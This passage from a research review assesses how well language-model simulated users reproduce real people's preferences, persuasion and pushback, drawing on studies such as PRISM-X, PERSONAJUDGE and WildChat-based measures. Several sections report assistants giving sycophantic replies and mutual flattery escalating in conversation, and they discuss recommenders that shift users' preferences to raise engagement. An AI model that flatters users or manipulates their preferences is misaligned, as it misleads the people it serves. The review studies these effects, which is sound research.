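The last row is the self-consistency baseline, which measures how often participants agreed with themselves. Besides ranking the assistants, they rated each one from 0 to 100, and the ratings implied a different order from the ranking for one in five pairs. Participants gave both answers in the same sitting and about the same conversations, so they would probably agree with themselves less after a week's gap.

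The twins can also be compared with a rule that ignores individual differences and gives every participant the same ranking: personal, pooled, plain, prompted. The published win rates imply that this rule would order about 59% of pairs correctly ($\tau$ = 0.18) and get the first choice right in roughly a third of trials. The twins that held their own conversations did no better, and the twins that read transcripts did only a little better, even though the transcripts included the person's own reactions to each assistant. The comparison shows how little the personal profiles helped, although a developer could not use the rule without already having the human results.

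The profiles dated from 2023, but that probably explains little of the shortfall. When participants saw the preferences they had written two years earlier, 92.0% agreed that they still applied. Just under half edited them, mostly in small ways, even though daily use of language models had risen from 5.3% to 32.3% of participants. But people easily agree with their own earlier words, and someone who sincerely asks for brief, neutral answers can still rank a long, flattering one first. The result is therefore evidence of stable opinions, but not of stable choices.

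### How twins can be right on average

Part of the explanation is that people and twins both tended to prefer longer, more specific and more sycophantic replies, to about the same degree. The pooled and personal assistants wrote more of these replies, so a twin could rank those assistants highly without using any information about the person it was simulating. The drawback for developers is that the simulated ranking also reproduces people's preference for flattery.

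The twins were also strongly biased towards whichever assistant came first in the prompt. The order was random, so each position should receive 25% of first choices.

| Who ranked the assistants | First position ranked best | Last position ranked best |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| Twins that read transcripts | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| Twins that held their own conversations | 44.9% | 7.2% |

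The prompt told the twins not to let the order influence them. Random ordering spreads the bias over all four assistants, so it largely cancels out in the average ranking but still distorts individual judgements. If a developer always listed the new version first, it might win only because of its position.

The twins' conversations were also narrower than people's. When they could choose any controversial topic, they tended to choose long-running debates such as universal basic income and remote work. People also brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, immigration to the UK, and news from after GPT-4o's training. Twins playing different participants resembled each other much more than the participants did, especially when discussing emotional wellbeing, where people varied the most. But giving the twins the participant's real opening message did not improve their rankings, so the choice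 of topic cannot be the main reason they predicted individuals badly.

Kirk and colleagues also examined how each side of a conversation responded to the other. A model scored every message from 1 to 10 for sycophancy and for relationship-seeking, which means treating the other party as a friend. For conversations with at least three user messages, they used a regression to predict each side's score from its own previous score and the other side's. The table gives the predicted change in the second party's next score when the first party's score is one point higher.

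| Behaviour and direction | Real users | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, from assistant to user | +0.057 | +0.057 |
| Sycophancy, from user to assistant | +0.151 | −0.084 |
| Relationship-seeking, from assistant to user | +0.074 | −0.016 (not significant) |
| Relationship-seeking, from user to assistant | +0.139 | −0.084 |

In conversations with real people, sycophancy from either side was followed by more from the other. But when a twin became more sycophantic, the assistant became slightly less so. The twins also sought a relationship from the first message and kept doing so almost regardless of what the assistant wrote. A developer who used them to test whether users and the assistant gradually flatter each other more could therefore miss the effect. The effects are small, though, and nobody varied the messages experimentally, so the regression shows which changes tended to follow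 others, not what caused them.

All these results come from an older model with a simple prompt. Kirk and colleagues chose that design because it is common in research on personalised assistants, and they say it does not show the limit of what simulators can do. The study did not include trained user models such as HumanLM, which might predict these participants better.

### Describing a person or copying past choices

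Survey researchers report much higher accuracy for "digital twins", models meant to answer new questions as one real respondent would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 0.72 for twins built from a dataset of 2,058 Americans, who answered hundreds of questions about personality, reasoning, economic choices and prices. The figure rises to 0.88 when divided by how consistently the same people repeated their own answers two weeks later.

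That ratio can make a weak simulator look strong. The same calculation for first choices in PRISM-X gives the transcript-reading twins 0.58 (40.1/68.8), but it also gives random guessing 0.36. On a survey question that most people answer alike, a twin can score well by giving the usual answer. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found this pattern with personality questionnaires, where many models with a low average error were staying close to people's typical scores. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) notes that the survey twins' answers also varied much less than people's did, as one would expect if the twins leaned on the typical answer.

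A person's earlier choices may be more informative than a description of the person. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 32 trained annotators compare pairs of assistant replies, choosing one or marking themselves neutral. They then gave a model up to eight of an annotator's past judgements and had it predict new ones. The model was up to 9.9 percentage points more accurate with these judgements than with no information about the annotator. The annotators' spoken explanations of their choices helped most, while records of how they moved through the page often made predictions worse.

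The 9.9-point gain is the best result among many combinations of models and examples, so the typical gain is smaller. Some of the best gain may also be luck, because the team drew the examples only once for each combination. The method worked less well for annotators who often disagreed with the consensus. An individual simulator would be most useful for these people, since an average already represents the others.

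Richer descriptions have worked less well. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports that profiles based on users' behaviour gave neutral or negative results when used to predict which replies PRISM participants preferred.

### Films and screen designs

Even average preferences can be hard to simulate. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Generative User Simulators for Conversational Recommendation*, Yoon, He and colleagues (2024) tested how well three early OpenAI models could play people looking for a film. The models had five tasks: mentioning films, saying whether they liked one, describing what they thought of it, asking for recommendations, and accepting or rejecting suggestions.

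When language models simulated users from only a title and surname, they kept naming the same popular films. Giving them a few films that a real person had mentioned made their choices much more varied. The models' requests were vaguer than people's. One person asked for films about extreme loneliness, like *Taxi Driver* and *Joker*, whereas GPT-3.5 cited the same two films in a request for a "gripping psychological thriller". The models did better at giving feedback on suggestions, and GPT-4 picked the relevant suggestion over an irrelevant one about 90% of the time.

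Yoon and colleagues asked 100 simulated viewers whether they had liked each film and compared the share of yes answers with the film's average rating from real viewers. For well-known films, GPT-4's answers correlated with the ratings at only 0.24. Another model answered yes every time. When the team randomly made each simulated viewer "not picky", "moderately picky" or "extremely picky", GPT-4's correlation rose to 0.75. GPT-4 apparently could distinguish good films from bad ones but answered yes too often when the prompt didn't mention pickiness. The pickiness levels weren't matched to real viewers, so the change improved the match with average ratings but didn't predict any individual's opinion.

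Simulated users matched people's preferences less well in a more recent study of visual design. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, collected 29 tests that organisations had run on UXtweak, a user-research platform, to find out which of several designs people preferred. The tests contained 78 tasks and had 2,073 participants. GPT-4.1 was given the same images and questions, along with a description of the audience. The design it chose most often was also people's most common choice in 53% of tasks. GPT-5.2 matched people in 65%, though that improvement could be due to chance.

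The study does not report how often a random guess would have been right. GPT-4.1's simulated audience picked an average of 2.6 different designs per task, so there were probably only two or three options in many tasks. In that case, 53% is not far above chance, and a team that let the model pick its design would often end up with one that users liked less.

The simulated audiences were also more evenly divided than the human ones. The study measured this with normalised entropy, which is 1 when every option gets an equal share and 0 when everyone picks the same one. People averaged 0.86 and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.93, which for two designs would mean splits of about 72–28 and 65–35. A design team using the simulation could therefore think that a clear favourite was only narrowly preferred.

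These results came from asking the model for 20 answers at a time from an audience described as a whole. When it simulated participants one by one, each with their own persona, the distribution of choices differed significantly from people's in 91% of tasks, up from 44%, because nearly all the simulated individuals picked the same design. Kuric and colleagues suggest that describing a population prompts the model to vary its answers without giving it a better understanding of people. This is supported by the finding that removing the demographic and personality details from the description made almost no difference. All three researchers work at UXtweak, which has a commercial interest in tests with real people, and two are also at the university where the study was based. The client data are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

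### Preferences that are too easy to learn

A simulator with exaggerated preferences can make a personalised assistant look more useful than it is. Gröner and Chiou (2026) tested this in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, using an assistant that summarised Wikipedia articles. The user edited each summary to suit an assigned audience, such as busy managers or young children watching television, and the assistant tried to learn from the edits.

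One algorithm showed the assistant the user's last five edits as examples. Another kept a written list of the user's inferred preferences and updated it after every edit. A third version of the assistant learned nothing and served as the baseline. The measure of success was how similar the edited summary was to the assistant's original, since a satisfied user changes less.

When GPT-4o simulated the user, both algorithms beat the baseline after a single edited summary, then stopped improving for the rest of the 20 articles. With 30 people and ten articles, the example-based algorithm produced no significant improvement. The list-based algorithm's summaries needed fewer changes by the end, but only eight people used it, and all of them seemed to be just deleting sentences. It also loaded more slowly, and more of its users dropped out or were excluded, so those who remained may have been content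 with minimal edits. Gröner and Chiou therefore conclude that neither algorithm helped people enough to justify using it.

The simulated users were easier to learn from because their edits were more extreme and more consistent. Suppose a user likes sentences that are $d$ words shorter than the assistant's, and the difference varies from edit to edit with a standard deviation of $s$. After $n$ edits, the preference stands out from the noise by a factor of

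$$\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{s}.$$

Suppose a simulated user cuts about 8 words per edit, give or take 2. After one edit, the average cut is already 4 times its standard error. If a real user cuts 2 words on average, give or take 6, the average is only about equal to its standard error after ten edits, so the assistant can hardly tell the preference from chance. These numbers are invented, but the actual edits differed in a similar way. When writing for children, GPT-4o wrote longer texts than people did (157 tokens against 88), with simpler language and a more repetitive vocabulary.

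People's edits also revealed less about their preferences because people made less effort. A user may leave a summary untouched because they like it or because they are tired, and the assistant cannot distinguish the two. GPT-4o, by contrast, rewrote nearly everything until the researchers added a step asking whether the summary needed editing. Using GPT-4o as both the user and the assistant probably also helped, since the assistant then only had to learn how GPT-4o itself would write for children.

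The human sample is too small to show that the algorithms are useless to people. Of 76 recruits, 64 finished. The researchers then excluded 18 for working too fast and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged. The second exclusion should, if anything, have made later improvement easier to find, because it kept only people who had changed the first summary. It is safer to conclude that the quick, large benefit predicted by the simulation did not appear with people.

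### When money is at stake

Participants had nothing at stake when they expressed most of these preferences. In PRISM-X, they also stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each assistant, and their highest bid went to their top-rated assistant 72.3% of the time. But the bids were hypothetical, and the twins did not make any. The assistant that participants used first, or wrote to most, was their stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time. They had been told to try all four, so this is weak evidence of what they would have done on their own.

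Companies already simulate stated intentions to buy with some success. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 human responses. A model asked directly for a number produces an unrealistic spread of ratings, so the researchers had it answer in words and converted the answers into ratings by comparing them with reference statements. The method achieved 90% of human test-retest reliability, a measure of how consistently people's own results repeat. This is useful for screening product ideas, but the method was tested against what people said they would buy, not what they bought.

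*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used real payments instead. It analyzed 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents seeking a partner for an adult child. The customer paid in 793 of them. At three points in each of 374 conversations, a simulator based on Claude read the conversation so far and the customer's profile, then wrote the customer's next message. A model judge then rated the real and simulated messages on a five-point scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

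| Simulated minus real score | Parents who never paid | Parents who later paid |
|---|---|---|
| Claude with a profile | +0.40 | +0.09 |
| DeepSeek with a profile | +0.43 | +0.10 |
| Claude, also told it may lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 |

Parents who never paid showed resistance in 25.1% of their real messages, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. They weighed up the purchase in 21.9% of the real messages and 40.1% of the simulated ones. Where one real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked "How much?" Chen concludes that simulators reproduce buyers almost exactly but cannot portray people who are losing interest. On this reading, telling the simulator that it may lose interest only moves the error from non-buyers to buyers.

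That conclusion goes too far, because even a perfect simulator would fail this test. Suppose 100 parents have had identical conversations so far. Fifty now write "Busy" and never buy, and fifty ask the price and later pay. Nothing in the conversation shows which kind of parent the simulator is playing, so the best it can do is write each message half the time. It will then seem too keen compared with the non-buyers and not keen enough compared with the buyers, only because the conversations were sorted by what happened afterwards. The last row of the table has this pattern, with small errors in opposite directions, so the instruction may have worked better than Chen concludes.

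The same reasoning makes the ordinary simulators look worse at playing buyers. A perfect simulator should score below the real buyers, but these simulators scored slightly above them. The share of buyers' messages that weighed up the purchase also rose, from 33.7% to 46.6%. The simulated parents therefore seem too interested in general, not only when playing people who will leave.

Better evidence comes from comparing what customers wrote after different moves by the sales agent, without sorting the customers by outcome. After a sales pitch, customers weighed up the purchase in 45.3% of real messages and 75.2% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, they did so in 3.5% and 4.7%. The simulator exaggerates how much more interest a pitch produces than a question does, so it has poor effect fidelity, and an agent trained with it would learn to pitch too often. The true effect of a pitch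 on either group is uncertain because the agent chose its moves to suit the conversation rather than at random, but both groups were responding to the same conversations.

Despite its title, the study does not test whether simulated customers walk away. It makes comparisons only at points where the real parent wrote something, so it excludes silence, the most common way to leave. No simulated conversation continued until a sale or a refusal. A model judge assigned the stages, and people have not checked its judgments, though a model judge from another company found a similar pattern.

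TRACER's test let simulated customers continue to the end, where success meant leaving contact details rather than paying. One prompted model left contact details much more often than real customers did, and another much less often, so developers can't correct for the difference by assuming that simulated customers are always too willing.

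## Whether simulated users change their minds as people do

A customer who came for a refund may leave with a new kettle. Anyone reading the transcript might conclude that the customer's mind had changed, but the same ending can come about in four ways:

| What happened | The customer's view afterwards |
|---|---|
| Changed preference | The assistant described a newer kettle, and the customer now wants it more than the money |
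| Revealed preference | The customer would have taken a new kettle from the start but had not mentioned it |
| Corrected mistake | The customer thought the refund window was open. They would still prefer the money but now know they can't have it |
| Compliance | The customer still expects a refund and says yes to end the chat |

Only the customer in the first row wants something different from before.

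Many simulated users cannot change their preferences, because the brief fixes their goal for the whole conversation. If the brief lists a new kettle as a fallback, a simulated customer who accepts one has only revealed a preference it already had. A developer can use this kind of simulated user to test whether an assistant finds the fallback. To learn whether an assistant persuades people, the developer needs a simulated user whose views change about as much as people's do.

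### How far people move

Researchers try to separate a changed mind from compliance by asking the same question before a conversation, right after it and again later. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people rated their agreement with political statements before and after a chat in which a language model argued for a set position. A month after a chat with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. Politeness towards the chatbot is unlikely to explain the effect that lasted. The effect that faded may have been compliance, or people may have forgotten the arguments.

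The wording of the question can also affect how much people appear to change their minds. *Just the Facts* (2026) raises this concern about an earlier experiment in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Participants rated how much they believed an AI-written summary of their view, which often included the evidence they had cited. A lower rating could mean that they had stopped believing that evidence but still believed in the conspiracy.

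People's replies during a conversation are also a poor guide to whether they are being persuaded. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model argued against participants' opinions on matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more than those who believed they were talking to another person. So a simulator may object as often as people do without changing its mind as often.

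How much people change their minds depends heavily on the setting. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

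To predict the results of this experiment, a simulator would have to reproduce both figures, not only their average, and bring up the policy about as often as people do. A simulated user instructed to discuss it every day would encounter far more of the covert arguments than the participants did.

### A measure of sensitivity

Suppose an assistant sometimes challenges a claim the user has made and sometimes endorses it. Let $p_C$ be the share of users who push back after a challenge and $p_E$ the share who push back after an endorsement. The effect of the assistant's stance, and the simulator's error in reproducing that effect, are

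$$\Delta = p_C - p_E, \qquad D = \Delta_{\text{sim}} - \Delta_{\text{real}}.$$

Here are two invented simulators with opposite faults:

| | After a challenge | After an endorsement | Average | $\Delta$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 8% | 14% | 0.12 | – |
| Simulator 1 | 14% | 14% | 14% | 0 | −0.12 |
| Simulator 2 | 40% | 28% | 34% | 0.12 | 0 |

Simulator 1 pushes back at the right overall rate but doesn't reproduce the difference between the two cases. Simulator 2 pushes back 20 points too often in both cases, so subtracting one rate from the other removes the error.

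### Pushback in the same conversations

Huang measured $D$ with real conversations from WildChat, dated between April 2023 and July 2025. Huang cut each one just after the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, prompted to play the user, then wrote the next message or declined to reply. GPT-6.1 Sol judged the real and simulated messages one at a time, without being told which were real. A message counted as pushback if the user doubted, disputed or rejected what the assistant had written, or insisted on their own position.

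The main comparison covers 855 challenges and 922 endorsements where both the person and the simulator replied. People pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. Luna pushed back after 27.1% of each. Therefore

$$D = (0.271 - 0.271) - (0.205 - 0.082) \approx -0.12,$$

with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to −0.08. Luna also objected nearly twice as often as people overall, unlike the agreeable simulated customers in most earlier studies.

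Luna did react to challenges in another way. In 21.2% of cases it claimed that the assistant had misread the request, with phrases such as "I meant", compared with 3.5% after endorsements. For people, the figures were 5.7% and 2.8%. Some of these messages were disguised insistence on the original position. If a share $f$ of them should count as pushback, the gap becomes

$$D = 0.148f - 0.122.$$

A language model that read 40 of Luna's messages classified 19 as insistence. With $f$ between 0.3 and 0.5, $D$ is between −0.08 and −0.05. If all of them count, $D$ is +0.03 and no longer differs significantly from zero. Luna's lack of sensitivity is therefore probably real, but smaller than the headline figure.

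#### Facts matter more than disagreement

A model also judged whether the assistant's position was correct, which shows more clearly what Luna was reacting to. These are the shares of replies that pushed back:

| The assistant | People | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user, correctly | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged the user, incorrectly | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed the user's claim, which was correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
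| Endorsed the user's claim, which was incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

People's replies depended mainly on whether the assistant agreed with them, while Luna's depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. The strangest result is in the last row, where Luna usually disagreed when the assistant endorsed the view Luna was supposed to hold. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, because an outside observer would wait forever to see anything cross the horizon. The assistant agreed that the observer never sees the crossing. The real user repeated the argument, but Luna objected that it fails because the infinite wait comes from the choice of coordinates.

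Luna pushed back slightly more after challenges than after endorsements when the assistant's position was correct, but less when it was incorrect. These differences cancelled out over the whole sample.

The judge of correctness came from the same family of models as Luna, so its "incorrect" labels may partly reflect those models' disagreement with a challenge. Huang therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 relabel 150 of the challenges. Under the new labels, both Luna and people pushed back about twice as often on incorrect challenges as on correct ones (49.5% vs. 25.4% for Luna, 26.6% vs. 13.8% for people). People may therefore pay more attention to correctness than the first labels suggest, though the difference in percentage points was still larger for Luna.

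#### Other simulators and attempted repairs

Four other simulators came closer to people's sensitivity, though the Claude models played only 200 of the conversations:

| Simulator | After challenges | After endorsements | People, same conversations | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 19.7% and 7.9% | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 21.4% and 9.4% | +0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 21.2% and 9.4% | +0.08 |
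| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 21.2% and 9.4% | −0.05 |

Sonnet and Opus pushed back far too often, but the assistant's stance changed their pushback rates by at least as many percentage points as it changed people's. Sonnet was 1.5 times as likely to push back after a challenge as after an endorsement, while people were 2.3 times as likely. Sonnet is therefore too sensitive when measured by the difference between the two rates, but not sensitive enough when measured by their ratio. Because $D$ subtracts one rate from the other, it cancels an error that adds the same number of points to both, but not one that doubles both.

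Huang tried two ways to fix Luna. The first was to put three real replies before the prompt, each from a similar conversation in which the assistant had taken the same stance. Luna's rate of pushback fell to about 24%, closer to people's, but Luna still pushed back about as often after endorsements (23.5%) as after challenges (24.0%). Three randomly chosen real replies worked equally well. The examples apparently helped Luna imitate how often people object but not when.

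In the second repair, the prompt instructed Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. The stance effect was then 0.12, close to the 0.10 for people in the same 360 conversations. However, Luna disputed incorrect challenges almost as often as before (52.0%, down from 53.7%). Most of the change came from endorsements of incorrect claims, where pushback fell from 56.6% to 41.3%. The prompt named the behaviour being tested, so Luna may just have been following the instruction. Luna also declined to reply in 13.1% of cases, up from 3.5%.

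#### How firm the result is

Nobody randomised the assistant's stance. The challenges and endorsements came from different selection procedures and differed in topic and date, so the 12-point difference among people does not measure how much pushback the assistant's disagreement causes. This is less of a problem for $D$, because Luna received the same conversations as the people, and a perfect simulator would reproduce the difference whatever its cause. In the largest batch selected by a single procedure, $D$ was −0.08, with a confidence interval that just reached zero.

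The judges are a greater concern, because Huang collected no human labels for these replies. On a separate public collection, the main judge detected only about 45% of the disagreements. $D$ was also negative across 100 conversations with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, but it was +0.02 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The result applies only to clear challenges. In a random sample of 50 challenges, people pushed back 8% to 10% of the time.

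### Moving towards other people's opinions

Someone can push back for a while and then change their mind. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) therefore offers a different kind of evidence, because it measured beliefs before and after exposure to other people's answers. In an earlier experiment, people had rated a statement about immigration or oil and fuel from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), then seen other participants' answers and had the chance to revise their own. The new study gave 12 open models the demographic details and personality scores of 341 of these people. Each simulated twin went through the same three rounds as the person it simulated, for 1,023 comparisons per model.

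The twins' first ratings often differed from those of the people they simulated. Even for the best model, the correlation between the two was only 0.31. Models trained to reason before answering tended to disagree with the statements, perhaps because they recognised the false ones, which made up two thirds of the total.

To measure social influence, Proma and colleagues compared how far a participant's first rating $b_0$ was from the average rating of the others, $\bar b$, with how far the participant then moved to the second rating, $b_1$:

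$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}\big(\bar b - b_0,\; b_1 - b_0\big).$$

A high value means that participants tended to move towards the others. The value was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight. It was highest for a small Llama model, at 0.55, and only a small Qwen model scored lower than people, at −0.02. The twins also changed their ratings more than people did on average, and a twin's changes correlated only weakly with those of the person it represented.

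Proma and colleagues conclude that the models conform more than people, but inconsistency could produce some of the same pattern because the first rating is part of both quantities being correlated. If a model ignored the others and picked a new random rating each time, an unusually high first rating would usually be followed by a lower one, which would look like a move towards the group. In that case, $\rho$ would be about 0.71 if the others' average never varied. The twins were told their earlier rating, so this example doesn't fully describe them, but the experimenters had deliberately set the models to give more varied answers.

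The prompt may also have encouraged change, because it asked each twin for a short rationale "explaining your update", which implies there was one. A prompt that also offered the option of keeping the first rating would be a fairer test. The twins had very little information about the people they represented, so twins with fuller histories might perform better.

### When the model gives way first

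In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) measured how much both sides of a debate changed their positions. They recruited 266 people in the United States and gave each a controversial topic, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. One group read a fixed statement opposing their view. The other two groups debated with GPT-4o for at least ten minutes, and in one of them the chatbot was also given information about the participant's background and opinions. The chatbot always started on the side opposite the participant's.

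The table gives the average change on a five-point scale, regardless of direction:

| Group | People | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0.75 | – |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The average gap between the person and the standard chatbot halved during the debate, from 3.46 points to 1.71. In most of these conversations, the chatbot moved further than the person. Participants noticed only a small part of this convergence.

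For people, the chatbot's effect is the difference from the first row, and neither difference was statistically significant. This is compatible with the 21-point effect that Velez and colleagues found, because Jiang and colleagues' comparison group read a counterargument rather than receiving no persuasion. A moderate effect also remains possible, since the 95% confidence interval for the standard chatbot's added effect runs from about −0.22 to +0.46 points. The measure ignores the direction of change, so someone who became more committed to their original view counts as having changed as much as someone who was persuaded.

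The chatbot in this study was the assistant, not a simulated user, so the results are only indirect evidence about simulators. But a role-play simulator is often the same kind of model, with the same kind of instruction to hold an opinion. If GPT-4o gives up an assigned position within ten minutes of debate, a simulated user built on it may be too easy to persuade. Luna's readiness to object seems to conflict with this, but objecting to a single reply is a different ability from holding a position through a debate, and the two studies used models about two years apart.

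### Changing the assistant can change the person

An experiment with real people randomly assigns them to assistants, so the two groups are similar on average. In a simulated experiment, the developer can give both assistants a user with the same persona, but *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two assistants may still not be talking to the same simulated person. A short persona leaves most of the person unspecified, and the model playing the user fills in the rest from the whole conversation, including what the assistant writes.

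In one example, two versions of a health coach talk to a simulated user whose persona is a 30-year-old man. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms and the other in general terms. The model simulating the user may play a serious athlete with the first coach and a less active man with the second. If the second man is more satisfied, his coach may be better, or he may just be easier to please.

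Let $Y$ be the outcome, $A$ the version of the assistant, $L$ the written persona and $X$ the traits that the persona leaves out. The simulated average for version $a$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid A=a, L] = \sum_x \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A=a, X=x, L]\;P(X=x \mid A=a, L).$$

In a randomised experiment, the last factor would be $P(X=x \mid L)$, the same for both versions. For example, suppose that patient customers accept store credit 60% of the time and impatient ones 20%, whether or not the assistant apologises first. If half the customers are patient, 40% accept overall. But suppose the model plays a patient customer 70% of the time after reading an apology, and half the time when there is no apology. Acceptance after an apology is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%, so the simulation shows an eight-point benefit even though the apology doesn't change how likely either type of customer is to accept.

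To detect this, Lin and colleagues asked simulated users about traits that the treatment should not affect, such as race, citizenship and political party. They tested six models in three settings. In one, a leading statement came before a political survey question. In the other two, an assistant discussed a book or a film either positively or negatively. The answers about these traits often differed between the two conditions, although two of the older and smaller models showed very little difference in the film setting.

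As a remedy, they asked the simulated users for further details, randomly chose some of the answers and added them to the persona in both conditions. This consistently reduced the differences in the survey, but the results in conversations were mixed, and one model hardly improved. Details about the topic helped most. General details such as region, income and education sometimes made the problem worse at first, which is inconvenient for developers because personas usually consist of such details.

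Some of the questions are imperfect checks. A real person might also describe their politics differently after reading a leading statement, and someone who has just discussed a book might be unsure how to answer when asked whether they had heard of it before. Small samples also produce some difference between conditions by chance. The experiments are good evidence that the simulated person changes, but they included no human participants, so they do not show how much the effects differ from those in people. The problem should be smaller when a simulator continues a long real conversation, as Luna did, because the earlier messages reveal much about the user.

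### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had the human results needed to measure the error. They used a climate experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries, who received one of 11 interventions or none. Three small models predicted each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and environmental action. Li and Ji compared these predictions with those of two regression methods fitted to human data. All errors are in points out of 100:

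| | Language models | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in a person's answer | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 |
| Average error in an intervention's effect | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models were almost as good at predicting answers but about half as accurate at predicting effects. Across countries, the two kinds of error were only weakly related (rank correlation 0.10), so a simulator that described a country's people well did not necessarily predict how they would respond to an intervention. Two further experiments, in 12 and 27 countries, also showed no consistent relationship.

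Choosing a prompt for realistic answers could make the simulated effects of an intervention less accurate. Li and Ji selected prompts using only people who had received no intervention, as a researcher would have to do before running an experiment. Adding answers from similar respondents gave all three models their lowest error in individual answers, but increased the error in effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For environmental action, Claude 3 Haiku's error in the effect rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. Similarly, the examples given to Luna improved the rate of pushback but did not make the pushback more sensitive to the assistant. In the ConvApparel study, real examples did help a simulator react to a bad shopping assistant, perhaps because the change in the assistant was obvious.

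Another prompt told the models to reason from a psychological theory linking values, beliefs and behaviour. It predicted effects best, reducing the average error to between 5.4 and 5.8 points, but improved individual answers only some of the time. It also made attitudes and actions far more consistent with each other than they are in people. The correlation between belief in climate change and environmental action was 0.11 in people, but in one model's answers it was 0.39 with the ordinary prompt and 0.75 with the theory-based prompt.

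These were older models answering surveys, and simulated users in conversation may make different errors. The warning still applies to the common practice of checking a simulator against existing logs and then using it to choose between new assistants.

### Estimating a shift from choices

Recommender system researchers faced the same problem before language models were used to simulate users. A recommender can increase engagement by finding what people like or by changing it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed estimating these changes in preference from logs before deploying a new recommender.

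The logs contain the lists of items that users saw and the items they chose, but not their preferences, so the method trains a neural network to infer them. At each step, the network estimates the user's next preferences from the history, and a fixed formula turns those preferences into the probability of each choice. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the choices in the logs. The trained model can then simulate users' responses to a new recommender, one choice at a time, and track how their inferred preferences change.

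Carroll and colleagues tested this on artificial users whose true preferences they knew. They first trained recommenders directly on these users. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning for engagement alone scored 7.49 on engagement, but −0.08 when they valued the same choices by the users' original preferences. Penalising shifts away from the original preferences, and away from those that users developed with random recommendations, changed these two scores to 5.28 and 6.21 respectively. Recommenders trained on the learned user model showed the same pattern. The test shows that the method can work when its assumptions roughly hold. But the artificial users followed a rule from economics, and the researchers chose a setting in which manipulation increased engagement, so the test is not evidence about how much real recommenders change people.

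The formula linking preferences to choices does much of the work, and the logs alone cannot confirm it. Suppose a shopper chooses between a steel kettle and a glass one. Let $v$ be how much more the shopper likes steel and $\beta$ how consistently the shopper follows that preference. A common formula for the probability of choosing steel is

$$P(\text{steel}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta v}}.$$

If the shopper chose steel 60% of the time in January and 80% in June, $\beta v$ rose from 0.41 to 1.39. The preference may have become 3.4 times as strong, or the shopper may be following the same preference more consistently. Both changes would produce the same choices, so a model can predict the choices perfectly and still be wrong about whether the preference changed. Carroll and colleagues found that their estimates stayed fairly accurate when the assumed formula was somewhat wrong, but they tested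 this only on the artificial users.

Logs can also lack variety. If the shop always showed steel kettles to people who had already clicked on one, researchers cannot use its logs to separate the effect of seeing steel kettles from the tastes that led the shop to show them. Carroll and colleagues therefore hoped for logs collected under many different recommenders. Randomly varying what the shop shows would let researchers separate the two, but not distinguish a stronger preference from a more consistent one. They need other evidence for that, such as asking people directly, as PRISM-X did when it showed participants the preferences they had stated two years earlier.
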